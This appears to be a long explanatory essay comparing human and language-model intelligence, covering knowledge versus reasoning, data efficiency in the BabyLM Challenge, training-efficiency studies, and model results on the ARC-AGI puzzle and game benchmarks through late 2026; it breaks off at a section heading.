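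But people have a lot of knowledge that no model has, such as where they keep their tools or how a colleague reacts to criticism. The premise should be that models have more of the knowledge the task needs, which is plausible for a history exam but doubtful for running a particular office.

A related view holds that language models are mostly crystallised intelligence. On this view, skills range from shallow rules that work only in familiar situations to the ability to understand any new problem and invent the concepts and tools it requires. Models have a great many skills from the middle of this range, which is enough to do well in subjects with plenty of training data, but they would be much weaker on problems unlike anything in that data. People who hold this view don't usually think models merely repeat text.

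They also admit that the evidence is mixed. Models play Diplomacy, a game of negotiation and betrayal, fairly well without special training. They have also become much better at chess since 2023, although their training data probably doesn't contain many more chess games than before. They play better when they have longer to reason, whereas a store of shallow rules would produce its answer at once and gain little from extra time. One could test the view further with a chess variant in which the usual advice, such as controlling the centre, is bad. People would also find this hard because they need time to unlearn their habits, so the comparison would have to include human players.

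### What a bit of knowledge is worth

Achille and Soatto (2025), in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, derive exactly how much time a given amount of knowledge saves. They consider tasks with an automatic check, such as writing a program that must pass certain tests. A system without knowledge could solve any such task by trying every possible answer, so knowledge helps by making the system faster.

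Suppose a solution takes T steps, and the system gives that sequence of steps a probability p. A search that tries likely sequences first needs about T / p steps to find it. If training raises the probability from p to p′, the search becomes faster by a factor of p′ / p. Therefore

log₂ (speed-up) = log₂ (1/p) − log₂ (1/p′)

The right-hand side is the information that the training data and the solution share. It equals the number of bits by which training has shortened the description of the solution, each of which halves the amount of search needed.

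For example, if a 20-step solution has a probability of 2⁻⁴⁰ before training, the search takes about 22 trillion steps. If training raises the probability to 2⁻¹⁰, the search takes about 20,000 steps. This 30-bit gain makes the search roughly a billion times faster. The same formula applies to material in the context window. A short hint about which technique to try might provide ten useful bits, which would make the search about 1,000 times faster.

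This supports the second premise of the exchange-rate argument, since a slow searcher with the right knowledge can beat a fast one without it. It also shows why the total amount of knowledge is a poor guide. A single theorem might solve an algebra problem that a billion bits about medieval trade would not help with.

Knowledge can even slow a search down. If training makes the correct solution less likely, the formula gives a negative number of bits. For example, when someone changed a famous riddle so that it had a different and often obvious answer, earlier language models tended to give the original answer.

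There is also a limit to how much knowledge can help. If a process with a description length of K bits generates both the training data and the new tasks, training can provide at most about K bits, however much data there is, so more data from a simple process soon stops helping. Human writing seems different because it keeps referring to further facts. Achille and Soatto therefore expect the benefit of more text to keep growing, especially for problems with long solutions.

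The result assumes that a reliable check exists, which is often untrue outside mathematics and programming. The ideal version also uses description length, which nobody can compute, but for a particular model one can calculate the probability of a given solution before and after training.

Achille and Soatto draw almost the opposite conclusion from the exchange-rate argument. They regard the information that shortens a search as insight, and call a system that succeeds through computation alone a "savant". With unlimited time, a savant could get everything right without learning anything. They therefore recommend measuring intelligence by success per unit of time or computation, which gives full credit for knowledge.

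Both sides can accept the theorem, because it states how much time a system saves with 30 useful bits but not whether those bits belong to its intelligence or to its starting context. An examiner measuring deductive power would give every system the same 30 bits and see which got further.

### Facts and the size of a model

The exchange-rate argument would be easier to test if we could measure a model's knowledge separately from its reasoning. Li tried to do this with 1,400 questions in seven tiers of obscurity, such as when a little-known museum was founded or what a particular computer scientist works on. A correct answer about a scientist also has to name something verifiable, such as a paper. Li removed questions that a model could answer by calculation or by following a rule.

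The idea behind the test is that a model has to store such facts because it can't derive them. A founding year between 1500 and 2025 takes about nine bits to specify. Earlier experiments suggest that language models can store roughly two to four bits per parameter (one of the numbers that make up a model's weights). At two bits per parameter, a model with a billion parameters could store at most about 220 million such years, even if it stored nothing else.

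Li compared the scores of 93 models with their published sizes, which ranged from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. Scores tracked size closely (R² = 0.91), rising by a similar amount with each tenfold increase. This empirical fit is approximate, and an estimate of a model's size from its score could easily be three times too high or too low. Larger models also tend to train on more text, so the fit alone can't separate the effect of size from the effect of more training text.

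After allowing for size, newer models scored no better than older ones. The estimated gain of 0.13 percentage points a month was statistically indistinguishable from zero. On common benchmarks, however, performance for a given size has improved very quickly. According to Li, a 7-billion-parameter model in 2026 can match a 70-billion-parameter model from 2023.

This difference counts against a simple version of the exchange-rate argument. If the 2026 model has room for about a tenth as many obscure facts and still does equally well, a larger store of facts can't explain its progress. Its developers must have improved something else, perhaps its ability to reason, its stock of general methods, or its practice on questions like those in the benchmarks.

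The argument holds if "knowledge" includes methods as well as facts, as its defenders intend. But then Li's test no longer measures the relevant quantity. Li divides a model's parameters into those for facts, procedures and language, but this division is conceptual, since the same weights can serve all three. Nobody can yet count the methods a model has learned in the way one can count the museums it has learned about.

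### Intelligence as knowledge of how to solve problems

Counting methods as knowledge leads to a stronger objection. Perhaps no general problem-solving ability is left once we take away all of a person's methods. Intelligence might just be knowledge of how to solve problems, in which case it would be confused to say that knowledge makes up for a lack of intelligence. The person who proposed the exchange-rate argument raised this possibility himself.

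Some evidence from people supports counting accumulated knowledge as intelligence. Training in one skill rarely improves distant skills, and some Nobel laureates hold foolish opinions outside their own fields, although a powerful general ability should help everywhere. Comparisons with apes also support this view. Scientific American describes a study in which two-year-old children did about as well as chimpanzees and orangutans on physical tasks, but more than twice as well on social ones. In one task, the children watched an experimenter get food out of a tube and then did the same, while the apes mostly bit and pummelled the tube. The human advantage may therefore lie partly in adopting methods that other people have already found.

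One reply is that copying well also takes intelligence. A child who watches a demonstration once must work out which movements mattered and what they were for, and may later repeat the action in play and discover more about it. On this account, children and apes differ in how they learn, and the methods result from that difference. It isn't clear from the study whether a general ability or a specialised social one is responsible.

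Another reply is that people with the same methods still differ in how fast they acquire new ones. A human beginner improves far more over 1,000 games of chess than a typical game-playing program trained from scratch. This suggests that people have something beyond a stock of chess methods. But developers have had little reason to make such programs learn from few games, because the programs can easily play more games against themselves. Their networks are also much smaller than language models, and larger networks usually learn more from the same data. So the comparison shows that these programs learn slowly, but it doesn't show that all similar systems must.

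If we define intelligence as the rate of acquiring methods, it is separate from the methods themselves in principle, but the two are hard to separate in practice because some methods are ways of learning. For example, a student who has learned to test herself after each chapter will get more out of the next book. If the definition also requires everyone to start equal, an examiner would have to decide whether to teach this habit to everyone else before the test.

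### Concepts and notation

Learned concepts also change what someone can deduce. In Achille and Soatto's example, a language model has to find the largest number x for which x³ + 5x² − 74x + 120 = 0. It recalls the rational root theorem, which implies that any whole-number solution must divide 120, leaving 32 candidates, counting negative numbers. The third one it tries, 2, works. After dividing out that solution, it soon finds the other two, −12 and 5, so the answer is 5.

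The theorem adds nothing deductively to the equation, but a person who had to rediscover it first might run out of time. Good notation also saves time. For example, multiplying two long numbers takes longer in Roman numerals than in Arabic numerals.

A defender of the equal start can reply that the examiner should give everyone the same theorems and notation. Test-takers would then gain an advantage by inventing a new concept during the test, but not by applying a theorem everyone was given. This seems right and is close to how mathematicians think about originality, since they don't consider a modern student more gifted than Archimedes just because she can do calculus.

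However, the reply works only for concepts that an examiner can list and teach in a reasonable time. Experienced mathematicians also know which theorem is worth trying, and often can't say how they know. In Achille and Soatto's terms, they assign a higher probability to the right first step. In a model, that knowledge may be spread over millions of parameters. Giving another system the same advantage would require much of the same training.

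### Evolution as earlier training

People don't start from nothing either. In one experiment, chicks behaved as if hidden objects still existed, although they had never met another animal or seen anything that this assumption would have helped them predict. Evolution had apparently supplied it. One could argue that a language model's pretraining and the hundreds of millions of years of natural selection behind a person should be treated alike, either both as experience or both as part of the prior.

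The usual reply compares how much information each process passes on. The human genome has about 3.1 billion letters at two bits each, or 6.2 billion bits, and it has to specify the whole body. A model with a trillion parameters can store about 2 trillion bits at two bits per parameter, over 300 times as much. The genome also can't contain any chemistry, law or French, because these are far too recent. A trained model may therefore start with nearly all of the answer to most exam questions, while a newborn starts with almost none of it.

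But a small number of bits can still shorten a search enormously. By Achille and Soatto's formula, 100 useful bits about how to learn would shorten it by a factor of about 10³⁰. The genome's small size therefore doesn't show that evolution contributed little. Evolution may have contributed mainly an excellent learning procedure, which would take up very little of the genome even though it took an enormous number of lives to find.

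Chollet would equalise innate knowledge about the world but not innate assumptions about how to learn. We could treat pretraining the same way, by equalising the facts it supplies but giving the model credit for what it has learned about how to learn, even though that also came from reading. But a model's weights don't store facts separately from learning methods.

We can therefore choose where to draw the boundary between prior and experience, as long as the choice suits the question. If we want to predict how well a system will handle tomorrow's problems, we should start the comparison today and include everything it has learned or inherited. To judge a learning procedure, we should start before the learning, at birth for a person and before pretraining for a model. It would be inconsistent to start a person at birth and a model after pretraining, or to count a model's training data against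 it while ignoring a person's 20 years of education.

### The machine that looks up every answer

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that could hold an hour's typed conversation on any subject by looking up its replies in a table. Its programmers have filled the table with a sensible reply to everything a person might type, then to everything the person might type next, and so on until the hour is over. The machine only finds the conversation so far and prints the stored reply. Block concluded that it would have no intelligence of its own, and that any intelligence in its replies would belong to the programmers.

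Requiring an equal start disqualifies the machine because it has stored answers. It scores zero on Chollet's formula, as Clara did, but scores highly under Legg and Hutter's definition wherever conversation brings rewards. If its table were large enough and also covered images and sounds, it could score 100 per cent on Hendrycks and colleagues' test. Rephrasing the questions, which they recommend for catching memorised answers, wouldn't help, because the table would include every rephrasing.

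The machine would also do well on success per unit of time if it can look up answers quickly. This is awkward for Achille and Soatto, who insist that the compact routines they have in mind are not mere memorisation. To exclude the machine, their measure would need to penalise storage as well as time. Choi's intelligence density does penalise storage, and gives the machine a very low score.

Testing its ability to learn wouldn't expose the machine either. If someone teaches it a new game during the conversation, the table already contains replies for that conversation, including some plausible early mistakes. So no test that fits within the hour can detect the machine from its replies alone.

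A table of stored replies for every possible hour-long conversation would be too large to build. If a person types 500 words in the hour and has only ten sensible choices for each, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, while the observable universe has about 10⁸⁰ atoms. The same reasoning limits how much of a language model's performance could come from stored answers. There are about 4 × 10¹⁹ different pairs of ten-digit numbers, and a model with a trillion parameters can store only a few trillion bits. A model that reliably multiplies random pairs must therefore be calculating, even if it needed a huge amount of practice to learn how.

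### A chess master and a gifted person without schooling

A chess master's skill combines knowledge and calculation. In a 1973 experiment, William Chase and Herbert Simon showed players a chess position for a few seconds and asked them to reconstruct it. A master remembered far more pieces than a beginner when the position came from a real game, but had almost no advantage when the pieces were placed at random. The master did better on real positions because he recognised familiar groups of pieces, not because his memory was better in general.

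An examiner could shuffle the pieces on the back row before the game, as in Chess960, so that memorised openings are useless. Masters would still beat beginners easily, because most of the patterns they know also occur in shuffled games. To make all their knowledge useless, the examiner would need a game so different from chess that it might be a poor measure of their chess ability. If the examiner instead counts knowledge against the master, the verdict depends on how many games the master has studied.

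Hendrycks and colleagues' test doesn't measure chess skill separately, because it covers what well-educated adults can generally do. A test can therefore count knowledge as part of intelligence without counting all knowledge, but someone has to choose which knowledge matters. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that their questions are selective and specific to English.

The choice matters most for a gifted person who never went to school. A woman who can't read but learns new tasks very quickly would lose all ten points for reading and writing on their test, and most of those for mathematics and general knowledge. If she did perfectly on everything else that doesn't require reading, she would score roughly 70 per cent. That is more than GPT-5's 57 per cent, but a mediocre graduate with a decent memory might well beat her. Chollet's definition could rank her above the graduate, provided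 the tasks needed only core knowledge.

An equal start should also favour her, but it is harder to arrange than it seems. In the early 1930s, the psychologist Alexander Luria gave simple deduction problems to farmers in Central Asia, many of whom had never been to school. He told them that all bears are white in the far north, where there is snow, and that a certain place is in the far north, then asked what colour the bears there are. Many replied that they had never been there and couldn't say. People with a little schooling usually answered that the bears were white.

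The farmers had the same premises as everyone else and could reason about their own work, but they lacked the habit, which schools teach, of accepting a stranger's premises for the sake of argument. Giving everyone the same text is therefore not enough to equalise the start, even for a one-step deduction. The examiner also has to make sure that everyone understands what kind of answer to give, perhaps with a few practice examples, though someone who learns quickly will get more out of those too.

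## How much data language models need compared with people

If a comparison starts at birth for a person and before pretraining for a language model, all the speech and text each has received since then counts as experience. We can then compare their sample efficiency, which is how little experience each needs to reach a given level of skill. When the experience is text, researchers usually call this data efficiency.

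### Words heard and tokens read

Children can learn a language from fewer than 100 million words, according to *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025). The organizers of BabyLM, a yearly competition in training language models on small amounts of text, treat 100 million words as roughly what a 13-year-old has heard, or about 21,000 words a day. Reading doesn't add much to the total, since a child who reads for an hour a day at 200 words a minute reads about 4.4 million words a year.

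DeepMind trained Chinchilla (2022) on 1.4 trillion tokens, and Alibaba reported training its Qwen3 models (2025) on 36 trillion. A token is about three quarters of an English word.

| Learner | Words, roughly | Multiple of a 13-year-old's total |
|---|---|---|
| 13-year-old | 100 million | 1 |
| Chinchilla | 1 trillion | 10,500 |
| Qwen3 | 27 trillion | 270,000 |

At the child's pace, hearing all of Qwen3's training text would take about 3.5 million years. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish how much text they use to train their newest models. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, mention hundreds of trillions of tokens, and 200 trillion would raise the ratio to 1.5 million. These totals don't include the attempts a model makes during reinforcement learning, which are also experience.

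But these ratios compare learners that end up with very different skills. A 13-year-old knows one or two languages and very little law, while Qwen3's training text covers 119 languages and most subjects people write about. So the ratios overstate how much text a model would need to learn what the child knows.

The amounts of training text also partly reflect developers' choices. For a long time text was cheap, so developers had little reason to economise on it. The rule of thumb derived from Chinchilla is to use about 20 tokens per parameter, which gives the best model for a given amount of training computation. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) reports that developers now use as many as 2,000. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) explains that a small model trained on extra text is cheaper to run afterwards. A larger model could probably have reached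 the same level with less text, but at a higher cost per answer.

### The BabyLM Challenge

BabyLM avoids the problem of unequal skills by fixing the amount of text and comparing what models learn from it. Since 2023, entrants have trained models on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a separate track. The organisers supply a collection that includes conversations with children, children's stories and film subtitles, though entrants may choose other text. Since 2025, the organisers have also limited training to ten passes over the text. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) notes that the rules don't limit the number of operations, so a team can still use a large network.

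The best-known test in the challenge, BLiMP, has 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar, such as "the keys to the car are here" and "the keys to the car is here". A model gets a pair right if it assigns the correct sentence a higher probability, so guessing scores 50 per cent. Other tests cover everyday knowledge, tracking which objects are in which box, and the past tenses of invented verbs. For GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, the model first gets extra training on up to 10,000 examples of each task. *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026) also lists tests of human likeness, which check, for example, whether people read more slowly at words to which the model assigns a low probability.

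Language models trained on relatively little text come close to people on ordinary grammar. Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon's *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning* (2026) gives the best scores on the BLiMP grammar test as 81 per cent after training on 10 million words and 86 per cent after 100 million, both from the model GPT-BERT. Individual people score about 90 per cent, and their pooled judgements score 96 per cent.

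On some tests, small-data models can also match models trained on thousands of times as much text. Warstadt and colleagues found that the 2023 winners outscored Llama 2 on the challenge's tests, although Meta had trained Llama 2 on about 2 trillion tokens. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that some 2025 entries scored about the same as a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on BLiMP, but every entry scored below both Llama and people on GLUE.

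Progress since 2024 has been slow. In 2025, the best new entry in the 100-million-word track averaged 58.4 on the language tasks, while GPT-BERT, the previous year's winner, averaged 63.0 when the organisers retrained it for comparison. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) reports that the highest English BLiMP score on the new leaderboard in May 2026 was 80.75 per cent. The models' everyday knowledge remains very weak. *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) reports that its own model had the highest score in the 100-million-word track at the time, 59.5 per cent on a test where guessing gets 50.

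The models also struggle with less common grammar. Bazin and colleagues describe a test of constructions that linguists cite as especially hard to learn from what children hear. A model with the older GPT-2 design scored 65 per cent on it after training on 10 million words. It was hardly better than guessing at forming questions, and training on 50 million words didn't help. Several studies suggest that children process grammar much like adults by the age of five, after about 50 million words. This is better evidence of a gap in sample efficiency than the ratios in the table, because here the child and the model have had similar amounts of language.

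Even this comparison favours the models, because a model that makes ten passes over 100 million words processes a billion. The organisers originally set no limit on passes, reasoning that people can also revisit their memories of what they have heard. Bazin and colleagues object that nobody has justified this assumption about how children learn grammar. Under Chollet's formula, a repeated sentence would count as further experience if the model could still learn from it.

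### Sight, touch and conversation

Words are only part of a child's experience. A webcam running for 14 hours a day until a child's 13th birthday, at 30 frames a second, would produce about 5 × 10¹⁶ bits of uncompressed video. Qwen3's training text is about 10¹⁵ bits, so by this measure the child has had roughly 50 times as much data as the model.

But most of those bits repeat the previous frame or have nothing to do with language. Children who are born blind also learn to speak, so sight can't account for most of the difference in grammar. Sight may matter more for everyday knowledge, such as what happens when a cup falls off a table, which people rarely write down because everyone has seen it.

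BabyLM has tried adding pictures, without much success. In 2025 the only entry in the image track did worse than the organisers' existing models on both language and vision. This may reflect the set-up more than the value of pictures, since Charpentier and colleagues acknowledge that the image data they supplied may have held entrants back.

Children can also ask what a word means, or say something wrong and hear the correct version. The 2025 challenge imitated this by letting a larger model teach the small one. In the winning entry, the small model continued a story, and Llama scored the result for coherence, readability and creativity. Models trained this way still generally did worse than models trained only on a fixed set of text. Better results would have been hard to interpret, since the teacher had learned from trillions of tokens and could pass on some of what it had learned through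 its scores.

### Training with little text and plenty of computation

Developers now have more reason to care about data efficiency. Kim and colleagues cite estimates that text on the web grows by 3 per cent a year, while the computation used for pretraining grows fourfold. At those rates, computation would increase about 1,000-fold in five years, but text would increase by only 16 per cent.

Kim and colleagues asked how good a model could be if it were trained on a fixed 200 million tokens with unlimited computation. That is about 150 million words, not far from the number a 13-year-old has encountered. They measured loss, the model's average prediction error per token on text it hasn't seen, so a lower loss is better.

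The obvious approach is to go over the same text repeatedly with a larger network. This helped at first, but then the models began to overfit, which means that they learned accidental details of the training text and got worse at predicting new text. Two changes helped:

- Much stronger weight decay, which keeps pulling a network's weights towards zero and so discourages memorisation. The best setting for the largest networks was about 30 times the usual one.
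- Ensembles, in which several networks learn separately from the same text and the program averages their predictions.

To express such improvements as savings in data, researchers choose a reference method and calculate how much text it would need to reach the same loss. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) defines the gain from switching from method A to method B as

data-efficiency gain = D(B) / D(A)

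where D is the amount of text the reference method would need to match each one. Kim and colleagues put the gain from all their changes together at 5.17, so the standard method would need about a billion tokens to do as well as theirs did with 200 million. This is an extrapolation to infinitely many, infinitely large networks. But much of the benefit survives in practice. When they trained a single 300-million-parameter network to imitate an ensemble of eight, it kept 83 per cent of the ensemble's improvement.

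They also report a 17.5-fold gain in data efficiency for mathematical text, where ensembles trained on 4 billion tokens did better than the usual method with 73 billion. These models had already had ordinary pretraining, however, so the figure shows how efficiently they learned from additional text, not how much text they needed in total.

Later work has found further improvements. Min (2026), in *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on a billion tokens and updated its weights after smaller batches of text. With this and other changes, such as regrouping the documents for every pass, the model kept improving for 32 passes instead of 8, and its loss fell from 3.124 to 2.946. Min doesn't estimate how much less data a model would need as a result. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, find that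 too much repetition does harm and that the computation is then better used on a larger network. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) finds that paraphrases of existing text can also partly replace new text, with diminishing returns.

These gains are substantial but small next to the ratios in the table. If a 5.17-fold gain held at Chinchilla's scale, it would reduce the ratio from 10,500 to about 2,000. Achieving it would also take a lot of computing time. Min estimates that training a 70-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion different tokens until it stopped improving could take more than 20 years.

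### The size of the brain

Some people argue that the brain learns from less data because it is a larger network, perhaps 10 to 100 times the size of a language model. Larger networks usually learn more from the same data. Evolution may also have given children a better starting point, an advantage separate from network size.

We can use Kim and colleagues' results to estimate how much size alone would help. With well-chosen weight decay and 200 million tokens, the loss of a single network with N billion parameters was about

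3.43 + 0.05 / N^1.02

This gives 3.60 for 300 million parameters and 3.47 for 1.4 billion. A network the size of the brain would reach 3.43, so increasing the size beyond 1.4 billion parameters would help little. Ensembles of 300-million-parameter networks had a lower estimated limit, 3.27, so in this experiment a better training method helped more than any increase in the size of a single network could. The formula is based on only four sizes, and size would matter more with more text. But it suggests that a brain-sized network trained in the usual way would still learn much less from the words a child hears than the child does.

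### Efficiency with data and with computation

Reports of progress in AI often give gains in computing efficiency, meaning how few operations it takes to train a model to a given level. These are easy to mistake for gains in data efficiency. As *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) explains, the computation needed to train a standard model is approximately

operations = 6 × parameters × tokens

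Suppose an old design needs 10 billion parameters and 200 billion tokens to reach a given score, and a new one needs 1 billion parameters and a trillion tokens. The new design is more efficient with computation because it takes half as many operations, but it is less efficient with data because it takes five times as much text. Ensembles, by contrast, use far more computation to reduce the amount of text needed.

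Patel and Han measured gains in computing efficiency by combining public model designs from 2019 to 2025 with public text collections from the same years. They trained small models on each combination and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better designs reduced the computation needed by a factor of 3.7, and better text by a factor of 12. The gain from better text is like a student's gain from a better textbook, which isn't evidence that the student has become a faster learner. In a comparison from a fixed starting context, the old and new designs would be trained on the same text, so only the factor of 3.7 would remain, and it measures a saving in computation rather than in data.

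The same caution applies to Anthropic's figures for training computation, which don't show how much text its models needed. In December 2026, the company's chief science officer wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models released that year took no more than 10²⁶ operations to train. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on LessWrong, adds that this includes reinforcement learning. Even if all of it had been pretraining, 10²⁶ operations could have trained a model with a trillion parameters on 17 trillion tokens, or one with 100 billion parameters on 170 trillion tokens.

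A faster fall in loss does not show that models have become more efficient learners. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that the loss of OpenAI's models on a fixed sample of the company's own code has fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it did from 2022 to 2025. More text, larger networks, better-chosen text and better learning methods would all lower the loss, but only better learning methods would clearly make a model a more efficient learner.

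### A thousand games

Games allow a cleaner comparison because we can count them. A person improves far more over 1,000 games of chess or Go than a program does, but this may be partly because developers haven't aimed for fast learning and partly because game-playing networks are small, perhaps 100 times smaller than language models.

The explanation about incentives is more convincing. AlphaZero played 1,000 training games in less than a second, so researchers had little reason to use fewer, and they have made rapid progress when they aimed for fast learning. EfficientZero, a program from 2021, did better than human testers on at least half of 26 Atari video games after about two hours of play on each. Kim and colleagues' results weaken the explanation about size, though they concern text and might not apply to games.

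The human beginner also starts with more knowledge than AlphaZero, which had only the rules and random weights. Before her first game of chess, she already knows what an opponent is, what a threat is, and why it can be worth giving up a little now to gain more later. She can read a chess book between games. A language model that had read widely but never encountered chess, and that could keep learning over 1,000 games, would be a closer match. If it still improved much more slowly than a person, that would be better evidence that they learn differently.

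### A slow training process can produce a fast learner

The evidence suggests that pretraining is a much less efficient way to learn from text than whatever children do. The gap is clearest for the rarer grammar that children master and small models don't, even when they get similar amounts of language. Nobody has measured how much more data models need to reach the same skills as children, but the ratio is probably far smaller than 270,000.

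A trained model learns from a page in its context window by a different process from the one that trained it. The BabyLM organisers considered testing their models by giving them instructions and examples as text, but concluded that 100 million words of training data was too little for models to learn reliably this way. They cite earlier research in which the necessary mechanisms developed only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, or about 20 to 40 times as many words as a 13-year-old has encountered. Some of the extra text therefore gives a model the ability to learn from its context window, as well as more facts.

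A model may need millions of years' worth of a child's listening to train and then learn something new in minutes. In 2024, Google gave its Gemini 1.5 model a grammar book and a word list for Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence on the web. Gemini translated English into Kalamang nearly as well as a person who had studied the same materials, but it was clearly worse than that person at translating Kalamang into English. Neither result could have been predicted from the amount of text in Gemini's pretraining.

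## Puzzles that require little prior knowledge

Gemini's training had covered many other languages and a lot of grammar before Google gave it the Kalamang book, so its translations don't show how well it learns from the book alone. A better test would use tasks for which stored knowledge is nearly useless. The best-known attempt is the ARC-AGI series, which began with the puzzles Chollet published alongside his definition of intelligence. The ARC Prize Foundation, which he co-founded, now runs it.

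### A grid puzzle

In ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. A hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the solver has to find the rule and apply it to a new grid. Here is an invented puzzle in this format, where B is a blue cell, Y is a yellow cell and a dot is an empty cell:

```
First pair
. B B B         . B B B
. B . B    →    . B Y B
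. B B B         . B B B

Second pair
B B B . B B B B         B B B . B B B B
B . . . B . . B    →    B . . . B Y Y B
B B B . B B B B         B B B . B B B B

New grid
B B B B . B B B
B . . B . B . B
B . . B . B . B
B B B B . B . B
. . . . . . . .
```

Many rules fit the first pair. For example, the rule could be that the third cell of the second row turns yellow, that every empty cell with blue on at least three sides does, or that every empty cell enclosed by a blue shape does. The second pair rules out the first of these rules, because the third cell of the second row stays empty. It also rules out the second rule, because the cell inside the open shape on the left stays empty despite having blue on three sides. The third rule still fits, so in the new grid the four cells inside the left-hand shape turn yellow, and the shape with a gap at the bottom doesn't change.

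Rejecting a rule is strict deduction. Choosing the enclosure rule from all the rules that still fit is what computer scientists call induction and philosophers would call abduction, as Case and Danger note in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*. Applying the chosen rule to the new grid is deduction again.

ARC puzzles require only core knowledge, such as what an object is and what "inside" means. Every puzzle has a different rule, so a solver can't succeed by memorising rules from earlier puzzles. ARC-AGI-2 puzzles usually combine two or more rules, and the designers removed any that a program could solve by brute force. According to the technical report *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), people take about 30 seconds on average for an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle and about 300 seconds for an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle.

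Language models did very badly on these puzzles for years. Willison (2024) quotes Chollet's summary that ARC-AGI-1 scores rose from 0 per cent with GPT-3 in 2020 to 5 per cent with GPT-4o in 2024. OpenAI's o3 was one of the first models to reason at length before answering. In December 2024 it scored 75.7 per cent, or 87.5 per cent with 172 times as much computation. ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025, and the winner of that year's contest solved 24 per cent of it. By November 2026, ARC Prize's results table listed several models at 98.5 per cent on ARC-AGI-1, and GPT-6.2 at 95.8 per cent on ARC-AGI-2.

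### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which the foundation launched in March 2026, uses small turn-based games instead. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of cells in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains the controls, the rules or the aim. A player might discover that one key moves a block, that the block can't cross red cells, and that the level ends when the block reaches a certain shape. The games contain no letters, numbers or cultural conventions, such as green for "go".

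The first level of each game is easy, and later levels require the player to combine what they have learned. There are 25 public games for demonstration and 110 private games. Half of the private games are for testing commercial models and half are for a contest. The private games are harder than the public ones, and their mechanics have little in common.

Ten members of the public tried each game at a test centre in San Francisco. The foundation accepted a game only if at least two of the ten completed every level the first time they saw it. On this basis, it says that people can solve 100 per cent of the games, though a typical person may not be able to.

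The score measures action efficiency, or how few moves a system needs compared with people. For each level,

level score = min(1.15, h / a)²

where a is the number of actions the system took and h is the human baseline, roughly the median number among the people who completed the level. The text of the report says the level score itself can't exceed 1.15, whereas the formula as printed allows 1.15², or about 1.32. This matters only for systems that beat the baseline. Later levels count for more, so for a game with n levels,

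game score = (1 × S₁ + 2 × S₂ + … + n × Sₙ) / (1 + 2 + … + n)

where S₁ is the score for level 1 and so on. A level the system doesn't complete scores zero, and the game score can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed. The final result is the average over all games.

Suppose the baseline is 20 actions on each of five levels. A system completes the first four in 20, 25, 40 and 40 actions and fails the last. Its level scores are 1, 0.64, 0.25, 0.25 and 0, and its game score is 4.03 / 15, or about 27 per cent. Because of the squaring, a system that needs twice as many actions as people loses three quarters of the credit. The baseline also leaves out everyone who got stuck, so a score of 100 per cent is well above what an ordinary person achieves. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored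 48 per cent on the public games.

The score depends on how many actions a system takes but not on how much computation it uses, so a system can think for an hour before each move without losing points. The score is therefore a reasonable measure of how much a system learns from each observation within a game, but not of how much thinking it needs.

### From 0.5 to 100 per cent

When ARC-AGI-3 launched, the best of four leading models scored 0.5 per cent. By late July, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.2 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 7.8 per cent, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

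OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports its scores on the private games with two harnesses. Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the standard harness, which carries forward only the notes a model keeps, and 99.9 per cent with a "provider adapter", which preserves the model's reasoning between steps and condenses long histories.

ARC Prize also found that Astra used fewer actions than the median tested person on 96 per cent of levels, in a test that models could hardly play six months earlier. This figure must refer to the runs with the adapter, because a system that efficient would score far more than 62.7 per cent.

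Astra recorded each game's mechanics as logical rules in its own compact shorthand. *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces a note from one game that lists the level, the direction a hub is facing and the lengths of several mechanisms. The model infers such rules from a handful of moves by induction, then plans a route to the goal largely by deduction, so the score reflects both. Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims about language models, called the result impressive but said the key question was how robust the ability is.

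Other companies' models soon reached similar scores. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, gives most of the scores with the standard harness.

| Model | Date | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October 2026 | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |

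The foundation also runs a yearly contest. Entrants must publish their code, and their systems run without internet access on limited hardware. According to ARC Prize's page for the 2026 contest, the results were due to be announced on 4 December. Faisal reports that Yi-Chia Chen won the ARC-AGI-2 track with 91.25 per cent, that four teams passed the 85 per cent needed for the grand prize, and that the team Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 track with 72.56 per cent. EconoTimes' *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) confirms that Chen's score came from hidden puzzles.

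### What the harness changes

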